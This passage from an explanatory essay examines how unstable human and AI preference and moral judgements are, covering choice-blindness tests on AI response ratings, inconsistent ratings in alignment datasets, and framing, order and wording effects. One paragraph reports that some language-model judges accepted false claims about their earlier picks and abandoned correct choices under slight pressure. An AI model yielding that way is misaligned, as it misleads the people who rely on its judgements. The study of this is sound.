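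Wu used the same method on the kind of task that produces data for RLHF. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. In four of the 20 trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

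People's justifications drew on the substituted text in only 21% of the swaps, so they defended the wrong response in far fewer than 91% of them. For example, one participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a muddled substitute that calls Lucifer a planet. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons matched the response the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. Nine participants noticed the swap but never objected, and described it only in a questionnaire afterwards.

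The swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the choice itself was arbitrary. To test that, Wu would have had to show people the same pair again and see whether they chose the same response. The pairs do seem to have been close calls, though, since participants agreed with the dataset's original raters only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A moral conviction should be harder to forget than a preference between two similar texts, which fits the higher rate of detection in the experiment on moral attitudes.

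AI developers sometimes use language models as judges in place of human raters, so Wu tested fifteen of them on 200 pairs of responses. After a model had picked a response and given its reasons, the next message calmly but falsely told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike people, the models still had access to their earlier reply. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, acceptance rose clearly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a much larger effect, so a model that can identify its earlier choice may still abandon it under slight pressure. When the message described the choice correctly but called the other response much better, the median model changed its answer in 91% of trials.

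### Inconsistent ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing sets of human ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with 21 language models and rated the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

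Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent | Median rater's own rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% | 16.3 points |

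Many of the paired items were not equivalent, which makes these rates less alarming. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In most of the others, the person had rated two different replies to the same prompt, and could consistently like one more than the other. Even identical replies may have been shown beside different alternatives. Kirk and colleagues showed people up to four replies at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting may look better beside three poor replies than beside three good ones. After that, they showed two replies from the same model at a time, so people may have rated some of the identical replies side by side instead of on separate occasions.

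The PluriHarms comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and expected different ratings for the other four. All seven contribute to the 36%, so a person who rated the more graphic of two requests about animal cruelty 20 points higher counted as inconsistent. Li and colleagues also created their prompts by asking a language model for eleven versions of each original request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept up to two versions of each. Some of the similar pairs may therefore have been written to differ in harmfulness.

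Even the three "equivalent" pairs are not exact paraphrases. One prompt about a nuclear reactor asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and its partner asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably think one is worse, but scoring one at 100 and the other at 0, as one person did, is much harder to defend. Across the three pairs, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The 17% is better evidence of unstable judgement than the 36%, although some of it could reflect real differences between the prompts.

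Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to say what kind of answer lay behind the inconsistencies. They took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and sorted them by hand:

- 25 non-attitudes (57%), such as a reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100;
- 14 constructed preferences (32%), such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54;
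- 4 measurement artefacts (9%), such as a reply that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1;
- 1 genuine but unsettled preference (2%).

The researchers sorted the cases largely by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other routine exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The sample also contains only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% figure does not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

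In the paper's analysis, dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The researchers used a different definition of inconsistency here. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. But a theme can include both mild and severe requests, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about child harm near 100 will look consistent.

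To see how much raters' consistency mattered, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five drawn from all raters, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Another 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Some changes would be likely with any selection of raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Comparing these results with panels drawn from a random half of the raters would show how many of the changes were related to consistency.

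### Inattention, noise and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several other explanations for the inconsistencies, the simplest being that raters were not paying attention. They argue against this one because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and content of the prompts. The second point is weak, because attention probably varies with content too: people are likely to read greetings less carefully than arguments about politics. Inattention could explain many of the PRISM cases, including the three scores for "Hello". It is less likely to explain the results for the sacrificial dilemmas, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded everyone who failed an attention check in either of the first two rounds and still found that 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint.

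Better statistics could also help with the problem. A model of the ratings could allow some people and some items to be noisier than others, and treat a person who prefers A to B three times out of four as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that a person with a non-attitude has no preference to estimate. They add that the errors are not symmetrical, because the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. That gap depends on the questionable measure of variance within themes, and a model could also allow for some raters being more lenient than others. The objection about non-attitudes is stronger, because no model can distinguish a firm opinion from a random answer with only one rating per person per item. Developers would need to collect repeated ratings before better statistics could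 help, and whether they should then discard the inconsistent ones is a further question.

Finally, the inconsistencies might average out. The three near-equivalent pairs allow a rough test, because if the errors cancel, both prompts in a pair should have the same average. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, both averages were 6.2. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and a larger sample would probably not close that gap. Either the wording swayed many raters in the same direction, or they saw a real difference between the requests.

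## How wording and order change moral judgements, and how much error this implies

Someone who rates the two reactor prompts differently may have noticed a real difference between the requests. Experimenters avoid this problem by describing the same facts in two ways and giving each description to a different group. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

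### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example, the disease problem, in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% of those who read about lives saved chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

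In 1996, the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill described the same flip of the switch in the trolley problem either as saving five people or as killing one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that more people agreed with flipping the switch under the "save" wording, although everyone knew that five people would live and one would die. The effect may not be dependable in trolley cases, since *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a framing study with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference in their choices.

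McDonald and colleagues estimated the usual size of such effects by combining 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral choice with a negative one. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50.

The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a *d* of 0.50 is a gap of 10 points. For a choice between two options, a standard conversion makes a *d* of 0.50 roughly the difference between 39% and 61% of people choosing the same option. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result, the most famous framing effect, has a *d* of about 1.2, more than twice the average.

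The average is probably too high. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which suggests that small experiments with weak results often went unpublished, and many results fell right at the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues used a method that adds hypothetical missing results until the small experiments are spread evenly around the average. Adding 93 of these lowered *d* to 0.22, roughly the difference between 45% and 55%. The correction is rough, because small experiments may find larger effects for other reasons, such as using more sharply contrasting descriptions.

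Neither average is a good guide to any particular question. Results varied between experiments much more than chance would explain, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.3. With an average of 0.50, most true effects would then lie between slightly below zero and 1.1. The averages also largely reflect one story, since 207 of the 243 effects that the researchers sorted by scenario came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Effects were about the same size for students and other people, and online and in person. They were slightly smaller when no lives were at risk (0.43 compared with 0.51), but only 25 effects came from such cases.

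### Order effects and expertise

The order in which people see cases can also change their judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and one other trolley-style case from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). The other case was either a version of the footbridge case or one in which the agent pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path.

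| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping a person by lever | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing a person | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Changing the order moved the average rating of flipping the switch from slightly good to slightly bad, where 4 means "neither good nor bad". The average rating of pushing moved much less. Of the people who saw the switch first, 24% gave both actions the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. People apparently tried to make their second answer fit their first, and found it easier to think worse of the switch than better of the push.

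Participants then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident, with opposite wordings. In the first, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small advantage for the philosophers, but it found none for either wording or order.

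Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on each trolley case as the others did. They also gave the two trolley cases the same rating less often (39% compared with 54%), so the instructions did affect their answers, but the effects of wording and order were as large as for the other participants. A minute or two of thought is still much less than a philosopher would give a case before publishing on it.

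Expertise does not make people immune to framing and order effects. Most of the philosophers had heard of framing effects, 13% claimed expertise on them, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, but none of these groups was clearly less affected. Among the 99 specialists in ethics in one comparison, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second, a larger change than among the other philosophers. Groups of this size are too small to show that specialists are *more* affected, or to rule out that they are moderately less affected.

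An order effect is not always a mistake, since someone who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch is similar and so have a reason to reconsider it. If so, the order should matter less once people have seen both cases. At the end of the study, participants said whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among the philosophers, 59% of those who had seen the switch first said it was, as did 62% of those who had seen it second, which is no real difference. In an earlier study, however, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found a 16-point gap between philosophers who saw such cases in different orders, so it is unclear whether general principles are steadier than verdicts on cases.

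### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, thinks that framing effects undermine *moral intuitionism*. This is the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Thomson's method, which starts from verdicts on particular cases, depends on something similar. In Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, which he published in 2008, an "intuition" is a moral belief of this kind:

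1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where such intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing affects people's moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

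If someone would call flipping the switch wrong under one description and permissible under another, and the descriptions don't differ in any way that matters morally, at least one of those judgements is false. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to know which moral judgements are true. It implies only that people need some further reason to trust their intuitions, not that all moral beliefs are unjustified.

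Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but thinks the second is too strong. People sometimes misperceive things, yet they are still justified in believing most of what they see. A small framing effect might likewise leave most judgements unchanged. On her definition, a frame *determines* someone's belief if the person would have held a conflicting belief had only the frame differed. The second premise should then be that intuitions are unreliable if frames are *sufficiently likely* to determine them, and the third needs evidence that this happens in many circumstances.

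Demaree-Cotton estimates the likelihood that wording or order determined a participant's judgement by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. One example is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man named Nick is selling a car that has a one-in-three chance of breaking down soon. When the buyer, Kathy, asks about the defect, Nick lies. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22% chance that order determined a given participant's judgement, and a 78% chance that it made no difference.

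Across 30 effects from the published literature, she finds that an average of 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief with a 45% chance of being false is not justified, and the 20% of judgements that would have changed is well below that. She also expects framing to affect everyday moral judgements less, because research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects where people have strong views, as on abortion, or are personally involved.

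Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's review come from changes in order. She leaves out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley wordings because they ask people to choose a course of action instead of judging whether it is moral. McDonald and colleagues also say they exclude mere choices, but they count the disease problem as a moral judgement, and most of their data come from it and its variants. The two reviews therefore cover largely different effects. If the disease problem is not about morality, the meta-analysis provides much less evidence against moral intuitions. But choosing which people to save seems to be a clear case of a moral decision, even if the question does not contain the word "moral".

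### How many people would switch

McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups' answers does not measure the chance that a frame determines a person's judgement. They are right, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 people in 100 would say "wrong" only under the first description and 30 others only under the second, the same percentage of each group will say "wrong" even though 60% of people would switch.

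Comparing groups does set limits on how many people would switch. Suppose that a share *p*₁ would give a certain answer under one frame and a smaller share *p*₂ would give it under the other. Let *a* be the share who would give that answer under both. Then *p*₁ − *a* would give it only under the first frame and *p*₂ − *a* only under the second, so:

**share who would switch = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*a***

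The experiment measures *p*₁ and *p*₂ but not *a*. Since *a* cannot be larger than *p*₂, the share who would switch is at least *p*₁ − *p*₂. If *p*₁ + *p*₂ is no more than 1, *a* could be zero, so the share who would switch is at most *p*₁ + *p*₂. If the sum is more than 1, *a* must be at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, so the share is at most 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂.

| Comparison | Shares giving the same answer | Fewest who would switch | Most who would switch |
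|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, original result | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Disease-type problems, philosophers | 79% and 32% | 47% | 89% |
| Disease-type problems, other academics | 83% and 43% | 40% | 74% |
| Lying to a friend or a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Good and bad luck | 66% and 62% | 4% | 72% |

(These limits treat the percentages as exact. With small samples, the true range is wider.)

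Demaree-Cotton's estimate is always the lowest figure in the range because she assumes that nobody would switch against the general trend. On this assumption, everyone who rated the lie to a friend as worse after reading the friend version first would also have done so in the other order. The last row shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. It comes from pairs of cases in which two people act the same way but only one has a lucky outcome. The order of the cases hardly changed the percentage of people who judged the two acts equally bad, and Demaree-Cotton calls the resulting figure of 96% "surely sufficiently reliable". Without her assumption, up to 72% of the participants could have been switching.

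The highest figures are also implausible. For 94% of people to switch in the disease problem, everyone who chose the certain outcome when told of deaths would have to choose the gamble when told of lives saved, and it is hard to see why they would. But some people do switch against the trend through ordinary inconsistency. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated six dilemmas a week later, 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint although the descriptions had barely changed. The true figure is therefore probably above the minimum, but a comparison between groups cannot show by how much.

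### How much error switching implies

If two descriptions are equivalent, anyone who would give them conflicting answers must be wrong on at least one. When half of the respondents see each description, at least half of the switchers' answers are therefore errors, on average. In the disease problem, at least 50% of people would switch, so at least 25% of the recorded answers must misreport what people value. In the car example, at least 11% must. By this reasoning, even Demaree-Cotton's 20% overstates the minimum error that framing implies, because a frame that determines a belief may still lead to the correct one.

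If the question is what is right, and only one answer is right for everyone, more answers must be wrong. If the certain programme is right, then 28% of the people who read about lives saved got it wrong, as did 78% of those who read about deaths, for an average of 53%. If the gamble is right, the average is 47%. Either way, the error exceeds Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold of 45%. In the car example, the error is at least 23%. But most of this error could come from ordinary moral disagreement, which would exist even if framing had no effect.

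These calculations assume that people's answers really conflict. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone could reasonably think they are equally good. The question doesn't offer that answer, so this person might choose the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other without making a mistake either time. The 25% would then measure how many people were close to indifferent rather than how many were wrong. This objection is weaker for dilemmas answered on a scale with a midpoint, because people can say that neither option is better.

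Framing effects may also combine. If five features of a question each had an independent 20% chance of determining the answer, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and notes that nobody had tested how moral frames combine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later results include one example, in which the effects of wording and order largely cancelled. Their statistics imply that when a disease-type problem came second, around 60% of people or slightly fewer chose the gamble, whichever wording they saw. People tended to carry over their inclination from the first problem, to gamble if it described deaths or to play safe if it described lives saved, and this offset the effect of the new wording.

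### Asking the same people both versions

The direct way to count how many people change their judgement is to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of moral framing effect. They argue that comparing separate groups cannot by itself show how widespread framing effects are or how much they count against the reliability of moral judgements. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgements. This claim is narrower than the claim that moral intuition in general is unreliable, and Demaree-Cotton could accept it, since she allows that some intuitions may be unreliable.

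The meta-analysis also includes experiments of this kind, from 19 articles, with an average *d* of 0.67. McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with the 0.50 for separate groups. When the same people answer twice, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the *changes*. People who differ greatly from one another may all change by similar amounts, so the same average change can produce a larger *d* than it would between separate groups.

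If people answer both versions close together, they may remember their first answer and repeat it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the share choosing the gamble on the first disease-type problem differed by about 42 percentage points between the two wordings. When the same people went on to the problem with the opposite wording, the share changed by only about half as much. Leaving a week between the versions would make people less likely to remember, but some would switch even if the wording stayed the same. Researchers could estimate how many by giving another group the *same* version twice. If 30% switched when the wording changed and 14% when it did not, framing would explain roughly 16 percentage points of the switching.

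People remove some of their inconsistencies when they get the chance to judge again. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a 6-point scale, then judged them all again. In the first round, people gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. That figure includes pairs whose ratings differed by only one point, and the average difference among inconsistent pairs was about 1.7 points, so it does not mean that 62% of verdicts were reversed.

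| How people saw the cases again | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% |
| Both on one screen, after people assessed the consistency of their first answers | 51% |

Seeing the cases side by side helped people judge them more consistently, while asking people to assess their own consistency added no clear benefit. This may explain why reflection did so little for Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, who had to imagine other descriptions themselves. In the newer experiment, some people recognised an inconsistency but kept it, and others removed one without acknowledging it.

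Two consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who rates one case 2 and an equivalent case 5 can become consistent by changing either rating, and matching ratings alone do not show which original rating was closer to the person's values. Putting two similar cases on one screen may also make participants think the researcher wants matching answers. The results are better evidence that people want to treat like cases alike than that their second answers are more accurate.

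### Whether the two versions are really equivalent

The argument so far assumes that the two versions are the same in every way that matters. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. People are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half full" can reasonably infer that someone has been filling it. Likewise, an official who says a programme will save 200 people may be implying that this is a good result, while one who says 400 people will die may be advising against the programme.

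In ordinary conversation, it would be sensible to take a hint from how a question is worded. In an experiment, the wording is chosen at random and contains no hint, so a participant who looks for one is making a reasonable mistake. The answer may then reflect the person's values accurately, but applied to different facts from the ones the researcher had in mind. In that case the person would have misunderstood the question, and the recorded judgement would be misleading without showing that their moral thinking is unreliable.

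In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel proposed a more specific explanation for the answers to the disease problem. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, and the usual pattern of answers is rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have followed the wording as much in the second problem they saw as in the first, and they did not. They also think experts on framing effects would have known the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the experts were just as affected. These are good reasons to doubt that the "at least" reading explains the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it, since people might carry over their way of choosing from the first problem to the second.

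Other supposed frames change a detail that plainly could matter morally. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton discusses, people judged whether someone was morally obliged to shoot one person to save several others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the agent was "you" and 53% when it was a man named Jim. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying yes for "you" and 9% for Jim. Sinnott-Armstrong treats the agent's identity as morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know far more about their own motives, abilities and likely distress than about Jim's. She seems right that this could justify some difference, but a reader who judged Jim differently without such a reason would still be inconsistent.

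McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to make such objections case by case, and that equivalent frames would still reveal unreliability. That is true, but the meta-analysis still averages over experiments that may differ in how equivalent their frames are. The average measures how much wording changes answers, but how much of that change is moral error depends on what people took each wording to mean, which few of the experiments could have shown. Even the range of possible answers can change how people understand a question.

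### Steadier judgements and conflicting ones

Some intuitionists never relied on verdicts about what to do in particular cases. W. D. Ross held that it is self-evident which facts count for or against an act, for example that breaking a promise counts against it. He denied that anyone can know what they ought to do once everything has been weighed up. Another intuitionist, Philip Stratton-Lake, suggested in 2014 that framing might not affect judgements about what counts for or against an act. People might disagree about whether to push the man, or change their minds, while always agreeing that his death counts against pushing him.

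*Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) tested this idea. In one experiment, 199 people read about a trolley case in which either "you" or a woman named Abigail could act. They rated how far they agreed that causing the bystander's death counts against acting, and that preventing five deaths counts in favour. Changing the agent made no significant difference, and a second experiment with 204 people had the same result. Andow concludes from the full series of experiments that the burden of proof now lies with those who think framing seriously distorts judgements about moral relevance.

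These two experiments are weak evidence that there is no effect. With about 100 people reading each version, a comparison on one question has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a *d* of 0.22, the corrected average in the meta-analysis. The choice of frame also limits what the experiments can show, since changing the agent may change more than the wording.

More surprisingly, about a quarter of the participants in the first experiment did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counts against an act. In the second, where each person judged two trolley cases, 17% gave inconsistent answers to that statement and 20% to the one about saving five. Either many people reject what Ross thought was self-evident, or they misunderstood the question. Someone who thinks Abigail should flip the switch might deny that the death "counts against" doing so, meaning only that it is not a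 good enough reason to let five people die. A later researcher reran two of the experiments with especially low agreement, adding simple measures to prevent such misreadings, and agreement rose significantly. Misunderstanding seems to explain at least part of the result.

If judgements about relevance are steady, they can help show what people care about, but they cannot settle a dilemma. Nearly everyone could agree that one death counts against flipping the switch and that five lives count in favour. To learn which consideration people think is more important, a researcher still needs them to weigh one against the other, and it is this weighing that wording and order affect.

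The philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests instead that answers may change because people have stable intuitions that conflict. Someone might always feel both that it is wrong to kill the one and that it is wrong to let the five die. The "kill" wording would bring out the first intuition and the "save" wording the second, so the person's answers would change predictably with the wording, unlike answers that reflect non-attitudes.

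On this account, each answer accurately reports part of what the person values, and the mistake is to treat it as their overall verdict. This is more a problem with the survey than with the person, because a researcher who uses only one wording will record one side of the conflict and miss the other. It also makes framing harder to correct for. Averaging the answers to both wordings would balance the two influences, but the average may not be what people would say if they had to decide between their intuitions, and some may never have done so.

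## How the question asked and the answers offered change the result

After settling on a description of the footbridge case, a researcher still has to decide what to ask about it. The question could be whether pushing the man is wrong, whether the person who pushes him deserves blame, or how many lives it would take to make the push acceptable. The case could appear alone or next to another one, and people could answer with a tick, a rating or a number. Several of these choices change the results, even though the events in the case stay the same.

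### The word for disapproval

Some psychologists ask whether an act is wrong and others whether it is forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, so comparing their findings directly assumes that people treat these words as equivalent. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) tested this assumption in *Wording effects in moral judgments*. They gave 740 online participants in the United States the same 15 stories, which included three trolley cases, a lost wallet, incest and cannibalism. Each participant rated from 1 to 9 their agreement that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", seeing only one of the four words throughout. About half saw the word with "morally" in front.

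The average answers were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap, 0.36 points, is small compared with the standard deviation of answers to a single story, which was usually between 2 and 3 points. The order of the stories mattered more than the word used. The trolley cases averaged 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last.

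Wording made a bigger difference for some topics. In stories about disgusting ways of eating, adding "morally" lowered the average from 4.09 to 3.37, presumably because people can find a meal revolting without thinking it immoral. Both averages were below the midpoint of 5. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that the choice of word affects how strongly people condemn an act but not whether they condemn it. This fits the averages, but some individuals near the midpoint may well have crossed it.

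Ratings of "blameworthy" need the most careful interpretation, because someone can think an act wrong and still excuse the person who did it. When the switch case came first, participants who rated whether each act was "blameworthy" did not clearly distinguish flipping the switch from pushing the man. That group had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

All four words express disapproval, and the study did not compare them with questions about what someone *should* do or what would be best. Such a comparison might show larger effects. In opinion surveys, people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, although the two mean the same thing.

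### Judging acts alone and side by side

The cases that people see together can matter more than the word in the question. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies, with 719 participants in total, in which the worse of two acts depended on how people evaluated them. An earlier conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment with six pairs of dilemmas. In one version of each, someone kills a person indirectly, through some mechanism, and saves 5 others. In the other version, someone kills a person directly, with gruesome violence, and saves 100. Some participants saw only the direct killings, some saw only the indirect ones, and some saw both versions on the same page. Higher ratings mean that the act is more morally right:

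| How people judged the acts | Direct killing, 100 saved | Indirect killing, 5 saved |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 0.50 |

People who saw one version rated the direct killing as clearly worse, and people who saw both rated it as very slightly better. "Reversal" overstates this result, because the gap among people who saw both was only 0.09, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The researchers' significance test shows that the gap differed between the two groups, but not that people who see both acts prefer the direct killing.

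The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Christopher Hsee's work on consumers. Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and a perfect cover, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, while people who saw only one offered more if it was the one with the perfect cover. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Likewise, a gruesome killing seems terrible without comparison. Saving 100 people seems good, but so does saving 5, so a reader who sees only one of the numbers has little reason to react more strongly to 100 than to 5.

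Changing the task had a much larger effect. When participants chose which act was more right, they picked the direct killing in 60% of the pairs. Another group did a matching task, filling in a missing number to make the two acts equally right. Someone who answers that the direct killing would have to save 30 people implies that it is the better act if it saves 100. By this measure, the group favoured the direct killing in 92% of the pairs. The effect also appeared when the same 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating.

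Filling in a number presumably makes people think about numbers, while choosing lets them base their decision on whatever seems most important, such as the violence. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found a similar pattern with 500 participants in scenarios that didn't involve killing. People gave more priority to a treatment's effectiveness, relative to patients' quality of life, when they filled in a number to match two treatments than when they chose between treatments or rated them.

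Landy and colleagues take the reversals as evidence that people sometimes construct moral judgements to suit the task. It is hard to say which task gets closer to what people value. For ranking rescue policies, side-by-side ratings are probably better, because the number of lives saved ought to affect the answer, and people who see one policy at a time may barely notice the number. But separate ratings are a better guide to how the public will react to a single case in the news.

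### Outrage in points and in dollars

Jurors also judge one case at a time. In the United States they can often award punitive damages, which a wrongdoer pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, asked people eligible for jury service about such awards. According to *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the same data, 899 Texans each read ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set the damages in dollars.

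To estimate how well juries would agree, the researchers drew twelve answers at random for each of 28 versions of the cases and treated the median as the jury's verdict. They then repeated this with new juries and correlated the two sets of verdicts.

| What jurors were asked for | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
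| Punitive damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and different ethnic groups ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment they deserved. But verdicts in dollars varied widely. In the most serious case, the typical verdict was $2 million, and simulated juries ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million even after leaving out the most extreme 5%.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point, such as an instruction to call a certain noise 5 and rate other noises in relation to it. Without one, and without an upper limit, people invent their own units. One listener may rate two noises at 200 and 500 while another rates them at 10 and 25, although both think the second noise is two and a half times as loud. Damages work in much the same way:

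**award = severity of the wrong × dollars per unit of severity**

Suppose two jurors agree that one company's conduct has a severity of 5 and another's a severity of 2. The first juror thinks in units of $100,000 and would award $500,000 in the worse case. The second thinks in units of $1 million and would award $2 million in the milder one. If each juror hears only that case, the milder case gets four times the penalty, even though the jurors agree on how bad both companies were. A scale from 0 to 6 with a description at each end gives everyone roughly the same unit.

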